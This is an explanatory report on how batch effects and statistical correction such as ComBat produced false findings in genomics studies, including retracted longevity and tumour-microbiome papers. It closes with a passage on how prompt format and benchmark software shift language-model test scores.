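The third dispute arose from the chips themselves, whereas the ovarian and ethnic-group studies had trouble with the timing of measurements. In 2010 Sebastiani, Solovieff and colleagues reported in *Science*, in *Genetic Signatures of Exceptional Longevity in Humans*, that they could tell from people's DNA who was likely to live to about 100. According to National Geographic's *Genetic signatures for extreme old age*, the study covered 1,055 very old people, 1,267 controls and about 295,000 variants, which are places where people differ by one letter of DNA. A model with 150 of the variants predicted exceptional longevity with 77% accuracy in an independent group.

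Geneticists objected within days. *Serious flaws revealed in longevity genes study* (2010) reports that Kári Stefánsson, the head of the Icelandic company deCODE Genetics, recognised the two variants most strongly associated with longevity. The Illumina 610-Quad, one of the chips used in the study, was known to misread both. He was convinced that such errors explained most of the 33 associations he examined, including all those that other scientists hadn't already found. He also said he could calculate from the published results what share of the centenarians had had their DNA read on that chip.

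An invented example illustrates that calculation. Suppose 20% of people carry a variant, whether or not they live to 100, but the faulty chip detects it in everybody. If the laboratory ran 10% of the centenarians and none of the controls on that chip, the variant would appear in 28% of centenarians (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100) and 20% of controls, and the study would wrongly link it to long life. Someone who knows that the chip's reading is 80 points too high can divide the 8-point gap by 80 to recover the 10% of centenarians run on that chip. The same calculation for a second variant that the chip misreads should give a similar share, so the explanation can be tested even without the laboratory's records.

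*Science* published an expression of concern in November 2010, blaming the use of several types of chip without the necessary quality control (quoted in *What's wrong with these genotypes?*). According to Alzforum's *Research Brief*, Sebastiani's team corrected the data and resubmitted the paper, but after peer review the editors decided the new results did not meet the journal's standards for this kind of study. The team retracted the original in July 2011. According to Retraction Watch's *Sebastiani group retracts genetics of aging study from Science* (2011), they still stood by the main claim.

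Sebastiani and colleagues (2012) then published a corrected study under the same title in *PLOS ONE*, with 801 centenarians and 914 controls. The new model used 281 variants and correctly classified 89% of both groups in the data used to build it. In an independent group, it correctly classified only 60% of the long-lived people and 58% of the controls. With 594 people in that group, this is clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but far below the 77% in the retracted paper.

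Only one variant, near the gene *APOE*, which earlier studies had linked to lifespan, met the strict significance threshold for a genome-wide search. About 15% of centenarians carried it, compared with 26% of controls, and the figures were nearly identical in the independent group. Yet removing it from the model reduced accuracy by only 1%, so the signature depends mostly on variants with weaker individual evidence.

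The source of the samples remained a weakness, because the team took 673 of the 914 controls, and all 341 controls in the independent group, from a database belonging to the chip's manufacturer, while the centenarians came from studies of old age. To check for errors, an independent laboratory read the 28 strongest variants again by a different method, and 99.7% of the readings agreed. This is good evidence that those 28 variants were read correctly, but weaker evidence for the other 253.

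### Do tissues resemble each other by organ or by species?

The fourth dispute began with an attempt to avoid batch effects. Biologists had long found that gene expression in a mouse's heart is more similar to that in a human heart than to that in a mouse's liver, which is part of the reason they use mice to study human disease. *Comparison of the transcriptional landscapes between human and mouse tissues* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2014) reported the opposite for many sets of genes. Lin, Lin and colleagues belonged to the Mouse ENCODE Consortium, a large project to map the working parts of the mouse genome.

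The researchers knew that in older data, different laboratories had handled the human and mouse samples at different times, so they collected new data on 13 tissues from each species in one laboratory with one protocol. The samples still clustered by species.

Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015), in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, reconstructed how that laboratory had run the samples. They asked Lin's team for the names of the data files and downloaded them. A sequencer labels every fragment it reads with an identifier containing the machine, the run, the flow cell (the glass slide on which the reading takes place) and the lane on that slide. From these labels they worked out that the 26 samples had gone through in five batches:

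| Batches | Species | What differed between them |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Human only | Lane on the same slide |
| Two | Mouse only | Sequencing machine |
| One | Both | |

Only the mixed batch allowed the species to be compared under the same conditions. Madhusoodanan reports in *Batch Effect Behind Species-Specific Results?* that Gilad announced the finding in about a dozen Twitter posts. The paper followed three weeks later.

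In their reanalysis, Gilad and Mizrahi-Man first reproduced the clustering by species. They then applied ComBat, a statistical method for removing batch effects, and the samples clustered mostly by tissue. The five main patterns in the corrected data, which together accounted for 56% of the variation, no longer separated the species. Other choices in the analysis made little difference.

Irizarry explains that clustering is sensitive to batch effects because it adds up differences over thousands of genes. Suppose a heart and a liver from the same batch differ by 2 units in each of 500 genes, so their squared differences sum to 500 × 4 = 2,000. If a change of batch shifts 10,000 genes by half a unit each, the sum for two otherwise identical livers from different batches is 10,000 × 0.25 = 2,500. Each liver is then closer to the heart from its own batch than to the other liver.

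The corrected picture is not necessarily the true one. Species and batch almost coincided, so a method that removes the difference between batches also removes most of any real difference between species. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man acknowledge this, and call the consortium's conclusion "unwarranted, not wrong". Irizarry, whose algebra in the first section is based on these data, also concludes that they cannot settle the question. He adds that a 2005 study had also found that human tissues resemble each other more than they resemble the same tissues in mice, and that later work traced the result to the use of different microarrays for the two species.

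A reviewer of the reanalysis suggested comparing the two mouse machines with each other and the two human lanes with each other as a partial check. A large difference within a species would show that batch effects can be that large, but a small one would not rule out batch effects from the machines used for only one species. Gilad declined, saying that the consortium had made the surprising claim and so had to rule out the technical explanation.

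Shin Lin, the first author, and his team sequenced the samples again in a layout that no longer tied species to machine or lane, and Irizarry reports that the clustering by species remained. This was the right response, and it answers the objection about sequencing, but it does not address the earlier steps, in which the team had collected and prepared the human and mouse tissues differently. Critics also noticed that most of the human tissues came from one sex and most of the mouse tissues from the other.

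The second run also made it possible to measure the effect of the sequencing batch. Sudmant, Alexis and Burge (2015), in *Meta-analysis of RNA-seq expression data across species, tissues and studies*, calculated the share of samples that were closest to the same tissue in the other species rather than to another tissue in their own. The share was 26–50% in the original data, depending on the method of analysis, and 41–67% in the second run, which used the same prepared material. Sequencing therefore distorted the original result, but it does not account for all of the clustering by species.

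Much of the rest came from the choice of tissues. Lin's team had included several that resemble one another, and Sudmant and colleagues found the same resemblance in an independent collection of human samples. When Sudmant's team compared only brain, heart, liver, kidney and testis, which all the studies had measured, more than 71% of the samples in Lin's second run matched by tissue.

Hardison (2016), in *A guide to translation of research results from model organisms to human*, considers clustering by tissue well established, but describes an analysis that sorts individual genes by whether they vary mainly between tissues or between species, instead of choosing one pattern for all of them. Of 6,283 genes, 1,245 varied mainly between tissues and 268 mainly between species. Most of the others varied little or fitted neither description. The old view that samples cluster by tissue largely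 held up, but new data were needed to show this, and correcting the confounded data could not have settled the question.

### A survey of nine data sets

These four cases drew attention because their claims were surprising. To find out how common the problem was, Jeffrey Leek, Irizarry and seven colleagues examined nine public data sets in 2010. As a stand-in for the batch, they used either the processing date or the group of samples processed together. They then calculated what share of the measurements varied with the batch and how far the batch overlapped with the groups under study, where 100% means complete confounding.

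| Data | Overlap between batch and groups | Measurements that varied with batch |
|---|---|---|
| Gene expression, bladder cancer | 29.7% | 50.5% |
| Gene expression, ethnic groups (Spielman) | 77.6% | 73.7% |
| Mass spectrometry, ovarian cancer (Petricoin) | 100% | 51.7% |
| DNA copy number, several populations | 29.2% | 99.5% |
| DNA copy number, bipolar disorder | 12.2% | 83.8% |
| Gene expression, ovarian tumours, first chip type | not given | 83.8% |
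| Gene expression, ovarian tumours, second chip type | not given | 62.8% |
| Chemical marks on DNA, ovarian tumours | not given | 78.6% |
| DNA sequencing, 1000 Genomes Project | 24.2% | 32.1% |

Batch and disease were completely confounded in the ovarian cancer row. They divided the samples in exactly the same way, so the share of measurements that varied with the disease was also 51.7%.

For the same reason, the last column may include some biological variation as well as batch effects where batch and group overlap heavily. The bipolar disorder data are more convincing evidence of batch effects, since batch and diagnosis hardly overlapped and 83.8% of the measurements still varied with the date. The survey also included three of the nine data sets because earlier critics had found batch effects in them. The percentages count statistically detectable shifts, which can be very small in a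 large study.

Other results in the survey don't depend on that count. Leek and colleagues found that the healthy samples from the bladder cancer study, analysed on their own, grouped perfectly by processing date even after the standard rescaling. In the ethnic-group data, some pairs of genes that rose and fell together in one year's arrays moved in opposite directions in another year's. A batch can therefore change the relationships between measurements as well as their levels, much as an interaction between model and harness changes the ranking of AI models.

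The date also didn't capture all the differences between batches. In the sequencing data, 32% of the measurements varied with the date, but 73% varied with one of the main patterns in the data. Biological differences could explain little of that pattern, so something else had changed in the laboratory that nobody had recorded.

Leek and colleagues recommended that laboratories spread each group evenly over processing times and sites, and record changes in staff, chemicals, storage and equipment. They said every paper should report at least the processing group and date of each sample. They also advised analysts to check whether samples cluster by date before looking for biological differences, and to include the batch in their statistical models. Irizarry later recommended randomization as well, because nobody can predict every source of unwanted variation.

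### Why the records mattered and the sample sizes didn't help

Critics could reconstruct the layouts because the data files recorded details that the original papers hadn't discussed. Microarray scanners write the date into each raw data file, and sequencers put the machine and lane into every read identifier. Baggerly and colleagues saw signs of the breakdown when they sorted the measurements by file name. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man could not have checked the layout behind the surprising ENCODE result if the files had held only a table of genes and samples. Critics later used public raw data in the same way in a dispute over microbes in tumours, which the next section covers.

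Stefánsson had no such list for the longevity study. He could estimate the role of the faulty chip only because he already knew which variants it misread. An unfamiliar fault would have been much harder for someone outside the study to find.

The records also have to describe individual samples. "One laboratory, one protocol" accurately described the new ENCODE data but concealed the five batches. For an AI evaluation, the equivalent is a log of the time, provider, model version, harness and grader for every run, because saying that all models were given the same test leaves out most of what could differ.

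Large samples did not protect these studies, because the same batch error becomes more statistically significant as the sample grows. In the invented example of the faulty chip, the variant appears in 28% of centenarians and 20% of controls, although the true figure is 20% in both. With 100 people in each group, a standard test of this 8-point error gives p = 0.19, and a researcher would probably ignore it. With 1,000 in each group, the same error gives a p-value of about 0.00003. With 2,000, the p-value is about 3 in a billion, well below the usual genome-wide threshold of 5 in 100 million.

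Measuring more molecules can likewise increase the risk of mistaking a batch effect for a difference between the groups. An algorithm that searches thousands of positions will find the one where the groups differ most, and in a confounded study the batch may well have caused that difference. Testing on held-out data from the same study doesn't expose the mistake, because the groups differ by batch there too.

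New samples can repeat the error if the layout stays the same. The third ovarian data set came from new blood samples and served as a blinded test, but its cancers also differed from its controls at positions that should have held no information. The independent group in the 2010 longevity study had different people, but its controls came from the same database as most of the original ones, so errors that distinguished the team's chips from the database's could recur. Lin's second sequencing run used the same material as the first but was much more informative because the layout changed.

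## Statistical correction in genomics and the false findings it produced, 2007 to 2024

Researchers who cannot rerun a badly arranged study often try to remove the batch effect by calculation. The best-known tool is ComBat, which Johnson, Li and Rabinovic published in 2007 and Gilad and Mizrahi-Man later applied to the mouse ENCODE data. ComBat works well when every batch contains the same mix of groups. When the mix varies, it can remove real differences between groups or create false ones, depending on a choice that many papers don't report.

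### How ComBat works

The simplest correction subtracts each gene's batch average from all the readings in that batch. But an average of only a few samples is noisy, so subtracting it adds error. Sankaran's *Managing Batch Effects in Biological Data* (2025) says ComBat's inventors had batches of about 5 to 20 samples in mind. More elaborate methods existed, but they needed more than 25 samples per batch, according to Boston University's *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data*.

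ComBat gets more out of small batches by combining information from thousands of genes. Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies*, describe its model, which extends the sum in the first section:

reading = gene's average + group effect + batch shift + (batch scale × noise)

The program then works in three steps.

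1. For each gene, it fits a regression with a term for every batch and, if the analyst supplies them, terms for the groups under study. It subtracts the gene's average and the group effects from each reading and divides the remainder by the gene's typical spread. This leaves the batch effect and the noise, on the same scale for all genes.
2. In each batch, it estimates how far every gene has shifted and how much its spread has changed. It then pulls these estimates towards their average over all genes in the batch, and it pulls hardest on the noisiest ones.
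3. It subtracts the resulting shift, divides by the resulting scale, and puts back the gene's average, group effects and original units.

Suppose one gene seems to have shifted by 1.4 units in a batch of five samples, while the average shift over all genes is 0.4. On the common scale, the noise in one reading has a variance of 1, so the estimate from five readings has a variance of 0.2. If the true shifts also vary between genes with a variance of 0.2, ComBat weights 1.4 and 0.4 equally and uses 0.9. With 50 samples in the batch, the gene's own estimate is much more reliable, so ComBat gives it more weight and uses 1.3.

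The program estimates its corrections from all the samples it is given, so adding a new batch changes the corrected values of the old ones. This is inconvenient for developers of diagnostic tests, who want to settle the rule before new patients arrive. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a version that leaves one reference batch unchanged and adjusts the others to match it. They also added a version that corrects only the shift, not the spread.

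ComBat needs a list of the batches, whereas surrogate variable analysis, which Leek and Storey introduced in 2007, looks for batch effects that nobody recorded, such as the unexplained pattern in the sequencing data from Leek's survey. According to *Systematic review of genome-wide gene expression studies of bipolar disorder*, the program removes the signal of the groups under study, searches the remainder for patterns shared by many genes, and turns each pattern into a new variable with one value per sample. The analyst can add these variables to the final model. *Blind estimation and correction of microarray batch effect* warns that a pattern may be an important but unknown biological difference. The method also cannot correct a completely confounded study, because its first step removes everything that coincides with the groups, including the batch.

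Both methods suit studies in which every batch contains the groups in the same proportions. Batch effects then cancel out of the comparison, as in Fisher's blocks, and the correction mainly removes noise. *Removing Batch Effects in Analysis of Expression Microarray Data* (Chen, Grennan and colleagues, 2011) compared six programs and found that ComBat performed best on most measures.

Espín-Pérez, Portier and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of statistical methods and the use of quality control samples*, found only small differences between ComBat and a regression that includes the batch. They also tested a form of frozen reference, two tubes of one person's blood in each batch, but it added nothing. The roughly 18 study samples in each batch may already have been enough to estimate the batch's shift. A reference would matter far more in a completely confounded study.

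### An unbalanced study, corrected in two ways

An invented study compares six patients with six controls. Batch 1 contains one patient and five controls, and batch 2 contains five patients and one control. The true reading for a certain gene is 29 in patients and 20 in controls, and batch 2 adds 6 to every reading. Without noise, the averages are:

| | Patients | Controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
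| True values | 29 | 20 | 9 |
| Measured values | 34 | 21 | 13 |
| Corrected, group left out of the model | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Corrected, group included in the model | 32 | 23 | 9 |

The measured difference is too large because most of the patients were in the batch with the higher readings. If the analyst leaves group membership out of the correction, the program removes the full difference of 12 between the batch averages. Half of that difference exists because batch 2 had more patients, so the correction also removes part of the real difference between patients and controls. If the analyst includes group membership, the program compares patients with patients and controls with controls across the batches, and finds the correct batch effect of 6. It then raises batch 1 by 3 and lowers batch 2 by 3 to keep the overall average. Every reading ends up 3 units above its true value, but the difference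 between the groups is correct.

If one batch contains only patients and the other only controls, ComBat cannot make that comparison. It stops with an error and an instruction to remove the group variable from the model and run it again. An analyst who does so will lose almost all of the difference between the groups.

Including the group looks like the right choice in the table, which contains no noise. Suppose chance raises the single control in batch 2 from 26 to 32. The estimated batch effect is now 12 from the controls and still 6 from the patients, so a regression gives 9. The correction then makes every reading in batch 2, including those from five of the six patients, 3 units too low relative to batch 1. A standard test on the corrected data treats those five readings as independent, although an error in one control has shifted them all.

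### Why more samples don't help

Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015) worked out how large this mistake is in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences may lead to exaggerated confidence*. They had encountered it when they used ComBat on their own unbalanced data set and included the group, as the documentation then recommended.

Their calculation compares the effective sample size with and without accounting for batches. When batches are accounted for, a batch with *a* patients and *b* controls contributes *ab*/(*a* + *b*), so a batch with only one group contributes nothing. In the invented study each batch contributes 5/6, for a total of 1.67. A test that ignores the batches uses the value for six patients and six controls, which is 36/12 = 3. The variance of the difference is therefore 3/1.67 = 1.8 times the variance used in the test, and its standard error is 1.34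 times as large.

This ratio stays the same if the study grows and keeps its layout. For a gene whose readings vary with a standard deviation of 6 units, the figures are:

| Samples | Actual standard error | Standard error the test assumes | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 14% |
| 120 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 14% |
| 1,200 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 14% |

(The percentages treat the amount of noise as known. Having to estimate it makes the smallest study slightly worse.)

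Nygaard and colleagues confirmed the pattern with random numbers for 20,000 genes, using this layout and these three sample sizes. They concluded that the problem is essentially independent of sample size. The one exception is when the batches don't really differ, because ComBat's pooling then makes the correction smaller as the number of samples grows, and the exaggeration fades.

Searching through thousands of genes makes the problem worse, because the strongest results are the most exaggerated. With the standard errors in the table, about 270 in every million genes with no real difference would have a p-value below 0.000001, when only one should.

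A published comparison of two multiple sclerosis drugs shows how much results can depend on how batch effects are handled. The researchers treated cells with Copaxone (34 samples), a generic version (11 samples) or other substances (60 samples), and spread the samples over 17 chips. Several chips held samples from only one of the two drugs. When Nygaard and colleagues tested for differences between the drugs, 2,011 genes passed the threshold if they first corrected the data with ComBat, compared with 11 if they left the data uncorrected and included the chip in the final model.

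These counts come from the reanalysis. The original team prepared its data differently and counted two readings of the same sample as separate observations, which exaggerates significance on its own. The 11 genes do not prove that the drugs are nearly equivalent, because the layout left little information for comparing them.

Nygaard and colleagues also reanalysed an example from the original ComBat paper, in which 30 samples in three batches were mildly unbalanced. The number of genes that passed the threshold fell from 1,003 to 377. By their formula, the effective sample size was about 95% of the nominal one, so the imbalance explains little of this fall. ComBat also changes the spread of the data, and small changes in p-values can greatly change how many genes pass a threshold.

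### 109,000 findings in random numbers

Zindler, Frieling and colleagues wrote *Simulating ComBat* (2020) after their own study of 69 people produced a suspiciously large number of positive results. The study examined DNA methylation, chemical marks that a chip can measure at hundreds of thousands of sites on DNA. Their software, ChAMP, is a widely used package that automatically passes each sample's group to ComBat.

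To test it, they generated random readings for about 758,000 sites in 48 imaginary people, half of them cases and half controls. The readings contained no real differences and no batch effects. They assigned the people to six chips with eight positions each, used the software to correct for chip and position, and repeated this 100 times. Any site that then differed significantly between cases and controls was a false positive.

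| Layout of cases and controls | Average p-value (should be 0.50) | False positives, usual threshold | False positives, strictest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 0.31 | 109,097 | 1,293 |
| Random | 0.41 | 5,597 | 24 |
| Balanced | 0.41 | 3,160 | 16 |

Zindler and colleagues then added mild batch effects and left them uncorrected. The unbalanced layout produced about 42,000 false positives on average, though the number varied enormously between runs. On average, correcting data that had no batch effects produced more false positives than leaving mild batch effects uncorrected.

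A second, smaller mistake helps explain why the balanced layout still produced inflated results, even though Nygaard's formula gives no loss of effective sample size for such a layout. Correcting for six chips and eight positions requires 12 independent estimates. That leaves each site with 34 independent pieces of information about the noise (degrees of freedom), but the later test assumes 46. The test therefore underestimates the noise, which makes its main statistic about 35% too large. The actual inflation was 72%, and much of the rest probably arises because ComBat also rescales the spread of each chip using only eight samples.

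This second mistake shrinks as studies grow, and false positives in the balanced layout became rare. In the unbalanced layout, they rose from about 156,000 in one run with 48 people to 518,000 with 768. This does not conflict with Nygaard's result, because Nygaard and colleagues enlarged the same two batches. Zindler's team added more chips of eight, which changed the layout as well as the number of people.

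Random numbers also reproduced some puzzling results from real studies. Price and Robinson had found 9,612 and 19,214 differing sites in two comparisons after using ComBat, and had warned that these were probably false. Random data in the same layouts gave about 11,300 and 23,500. In a third comparison, by Buhule and colleagues, the real data gave 94,191 sites and the random data about 103,200. The correction alone was therefore enough to produce counts as large as those reported, though this doesn't prove that every site was a false positive.

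Leaving the group out of the model prevented nearly all the false positives, but in the unbalanced layout it also raised the average p-value to 0.58 and hid differences that Zindler's team had planted. In a random layout it did little harm, because chance usually spreads the groups fairly evenly. Zindler and colleagues therefore recommend randomizing the samples and running ComBat without the group. When batch effects were present, correction generally helped to detect the planted differences.

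No one knows how many published results have this problem. Zindler and colleagues examined 54 papers from 2018 onwards that used ComBat on methylation data, and none described its layout and settings well enough for them to recreate the analysis. Almost three quarters reported little beyond having used ComBat.

### Keeping the batch in the final model

The simplest remedy is to leave the data unadjusted and include the batch in the model that tests for group differences. The program then estimates both effects together, so the uncertainty in the group effect includes the uncertainty in the batch effect. In the invented study, the estimated difference would still be 9, but with the correct standard error. This method reduced the number of genes from 2,011 to 11.

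Some analyses cannot include a batch term. A clustering program, for example, may accept only a table of readings, so researchers have to correct the data first. Correction makes the samples correlated, because each corrected sample depends on the others in its batch. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a remedy called ComBat+Cor, in which the analyst calculates the correlation from the experiment's layout and uses a test designed for correlated data.

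A simulation compared ComBat with ComBat+Cor, using the layout of the bladder cancer study from Leek's survey. Of that study's 57 samples, 20 were in batches that contained only cancers or only controls, so they added nothing to the effective sample size. The simulation had 20,000 genes, of which 2,000 really differed between cancers and controls. At a threshold meant to keep false discoveries to 5% of the genes identified, ComBat identified 3,264 genes, of which 39% were false, while ComBat+Cor identified 2,001, of which 4% were false.

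The next table compares four methods at the ordinary 5% level. Each cell gives the share of unchanged genes that the method wrongly reported as changed, then the share of real differences that it found.

| Method | Small batch effects | Large shifts and large changes in spread |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 33% / 97% | 31% / 77% |
| ComBat, then a standard test | 18% / 100% | 4% / 98% |
| ComBat+Cor | 5% / 99% | 1% / 93% |
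| Batch in the final model | 5% / 99% | 8% / 90% |

When batch effects were small, including batch as a variable in the final model worked as well as ComBat+Cor and was simpler. It worked less well when the spread of the readings also differed between batches, because ordinary regression assumes equal noise in every batch. Standard ComBat adjusts for differences in spread and gave the best results in that case. This was partly luck, because it overestimated the noise, which offset its usual exaggeration of statistical significance.

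ComBat+Cor works only if the analyst adds a small amount of artificial noise. With far too little noise, it found only 18% of the real differences in one simulation. Li and colleagues recommend a range that avoided this problem, but an analyst who can include the batch in the final model doesn't have to choose a noise level.

### Microbes in tumours

The most prominent failure of correction came from a search for bacteria and viruses in cancer. *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore, Kopylova and colleagues, 2020) used The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of DNA and RNA sequences from tumours, healthy tissue and blood. The team took the fragments that didn't match the human genome, compared them with a database of microbes, and counted how many came from each genus. From these counts, machine-learning models could tell most of the 33 cancer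 types apart, many with 95% to 100% accuracy. The team also reported microbial signatures in blood, which suggested a new way to test for cancer. Other papers cited the work about 600 times, and it was central to the founding of the company Micronoma.

The data came from several sequencing centres, so Poore and colleagues used Voom-SNM to remove differences between the centres. SNM stands for supervised normalization of microarrays, where "supervised" means that the analyst specifies which biological differences to preserve, much like including the group in ComBat.

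Gihawi, Ge and colleagues became suspicious because several of the models relied on microbes that are implausible in people, including species from extreme environments. They found two separate errors, which they reported in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023).

One error was in the counts. Many human fragments fail to match the human genome at the first attempt, and 1.4 to 3.3 million of these remained per sample in the 1,255 samples that Gihawi's team checked. The database of microbes lacked the human genome and included unfinished bacterial genomes, some of which contain stretches of human DNA by mistake. The program therefore labelled human fragments as bacteria. In bladder cancer, Poore and colleagues had counted an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* fragments per sample, compared with 36 in the recount.

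The other error was in the correction, which turned identical counts of zero into different values. The original counts of *Hepandensovirus*, a shrimp virus, were zero in every sample but one, including all 79 samples of one adrenal gland cancer. After correction, 71 of those 79 samples had exactly the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 of the other samples in the collection had a value that low or lower. A learning program could therefore recognise the cancer almost perfectly from this number, and the virus was the most important microbe for doing so.

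To see how far such tags could explain the results, Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumours and 66 genera for which every original count was zero. They replaced the zeros with Poore's corrected values and ran Poore's code. The resulting models identified the 32 cancer types with a median sensitivity of 94% and a median specificity of 90%, and 14 of the 32 models did at least as well as the published ones. Baggerly's test of the ovarian cancer data also looked for a signal where there should have been none, but this test is stronger evidence because identical zeros cannot contain any information about cancer.

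Gihawi and colleagues didn't identify the exact step that went wrong, but the layout of the data suggests an explanation. Hospitals specialise in certain cancers, as Sankaran points out, so hospital and cancer type overlap. Voom takes the logarithm of each count relative to the sample's total, which already turns identical zeros into different numbers. If the correction then adds or subtracts a different amount for each hospital or centre, the resulting numbers indicate where a sample came from, and therefore its probable cancer type.

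Gerry Tonkin-Hill explored this with a simulation in *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses*, and Sankaran describes the results. The method worked when each condition was equally common in all batches, but otherwise created a false difference. Sankaran adds that the simulation was quite unrealistic, so it shows the mechanism is possible but not that it produced these tags.

In *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024) defended their original work, pointing out that they had never given the correction program the cancer types. They also trained new models within single sequencing centres, once on the raw counts and once on the corrected ones. The two versions were equally accurate and relied on similar microbes, and a newer correction method gave the same result. As for the counts,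 the team found human contamination in only about 1% of the genomes in their databases, and said that their critics had found more human fragments by using a reference genome that didn't exist in 2020. When they repeated the analysis with Gihawi's procedure, they still found differences between cancers.

The first argument is weak, because a program that is given each sample's hospital doesn't need to be given its cancer type. Comparing samples within single centres is much better, since it is a form of blocking. The result suggests that the raw counts contained some information about cancer type, although that information could have come from miscounted human DNA or from differences between hospitals that used the same centre. It can't show that the correction was harmless, because any amount the program subtracted from a whole centre is the same for every sample there and so drops out of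 the comparison. Neither argument explains how the models could work on data that had consisted entirely of zeros before the correction.

*Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024. According to the notice, reprinted in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA to cancer* (2024), expert reviewers considered both the criticism and the reply and confirmed that some findings were affected and the corresponding conclusions were no longer supported. All the authors agreed to the retraction. Rob Knight, who led the study, still maintained that its major conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

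More than a dozen other studies had by then reused the data. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew a paper on predicting survival and drug response after reanalysing their data with updated methods and failing to reproduce the results. Another journal published an *Expression of Concern* (2024) about a paper on adrenal cancer, and the researchers agreed to repeat their analysis. These later papers had inherited the same errors, so they could not serve as independent confirmation.

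In September 2025 Steven Salzberg, one of Gihawi's co-authors, and his colleagues published a recount of the microbial content in 5,734 samples from 25 cancer types. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* reports that most of the earlier counts were far too high, often by a factor of more than 1,000. Salzberg told ecancer that his team had found no association with microbes for many types of cancer (*In extensive sequencing study scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome*).

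Despite the recount, some links between microbes and cancer are well established, such as those between papillomavirus and cervical cancer and between *Helicobacter pylori* and stomach cancer. But tumours and blood contain very little microbial DNA. A review, *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, explains that contamination and differences between sequencing centres can determine the results in such samples, but matter less in stool, which is full of microbes. In February 2026, Salzberg, Chia and colleagues, including Irizarry, called for stricter standards in *Setting higher standards for reports of microbial species in human cancers*.

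### Correcting data from single cells

Correction is harder to check in data from newer instruments that measure gene expression in individual cells. Two batches may contain different cell types in unknown proportions, so the analyst often has no reliable group label to put into a model. Many programs instead match similar cells across batches and shift the data until the matched cells overlap.

Sankaran warns that these programs will try to match the batches even if they have no biology in common. If each batch contained a single, different type of immune cell, a program might merge the two types into one. He points to a statistical test that Ma and colleagues published in 2024 for checking whether two data sets can sensibly be aligned.

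CellANOVA, also from 2024, uses controls, which are samples the analyst chooses because they should be biologically alike, such as those from healthy people or those taken before treatment. It treats the differences among these controls as batch effects and removes variation of the same kind from all the samples. The result depends on the controls being alike. If the healthy people at one hospital were much older than those at another, the program would treat the effects of age as batch effects and remove them from the patients' data too.

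Analysts can also adapt Zindler's test by splitting one batch at random into two halves and correcting them as if they were separate batches. The halves differ only by chance, so any substantial change is an artefact of the method. Sankaran suggests analysing each batch separately, without correction, to see whether the main results recur.

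## Prompt format and benchmark software in language-model tests, from 2021

A badly arranged language-model test is easier to rerun than a badly arranged genomics study, because researchers can put the same questions to a model in a new format instead of processing samples again. Researchers have done this since 2021, and small details of format and software have sometimes changed scores by more than the differences between models.

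### Early findings, 2021 to 2024

The early work used few-shot prompts, in which the tester puts a few solved examples before the question. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) kept the examples the same and changed only their order. Depending on the order, models' results ranged from close to the best then known to no better than guessing. This happened with models of every size, and a good order for one model did not carry over to another. *Order Matters* (2025) cites another finding from 2021, that the order could change the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3 by tens of percentage points.

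In 2023 the company Hugging Face ran a public ranking of open models, the Open LLM Leaderboard. One of its tests was MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes running MMLU with the original code, a package from the research group EleutherAI, and Stanford's HELM package. The same models got different scores depending on the software.

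Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied the formatting of few-shot prompts without changing their meaning. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats, though typical differences were smaller. More importantly for comparisons between models, how well a format worked for one model was only weakly related to how well it worked for another, so giving every model the same format may still favour one of them.

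Multiple-choice tests had the same weakness. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) found that reordering the answer choices or changing the method of selecting an answer shifted some models by as many as 8 places in the ranking. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) shuffled the answers among the choice labels and found that every model's accuracy fell, but by different amounts.

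Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) states that developers reported MMLU scores obtained with non-standard prompting, which made the scores hard to compare. If each developer picks a prompt format for its own model, format and model are completely confounded.

### How software turns a reply into a score

A package can score a multiple-choice question by labelling the options A to D and comparing the probabilities the model gives to the four letters, by comparing the probabilities of the full answer texts, or by letting the model write a reply and searching it for an answer.

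These methods can give different results for the same model. Suppose the options are "Nothing happens to you" and "You die". The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words. If the model gives each word of the longer answer a probability of 0.5, the whole answer gets 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. If it gives each word of the shorter answer only 0.3, that answer still gets 0.09 and is selected. The model might well choose the longer answer if the prompt listed both and asked for a letter.

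In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran the small open model Qwen2.5-7B in three benchmark packages with the same nominal settings. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, it scored 46.0% in EleutherAI's package, 61.7% in HELM and 67.7% in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's package. On BBQ, a test of social bias, it scored 91.0% in HELM and 68.3% in Inspect. Because the model scored higher in Inspect than in HELM on TruthfulQA but lower on BBQ, no fixed correction could convert HELM scores into Inspect scores.

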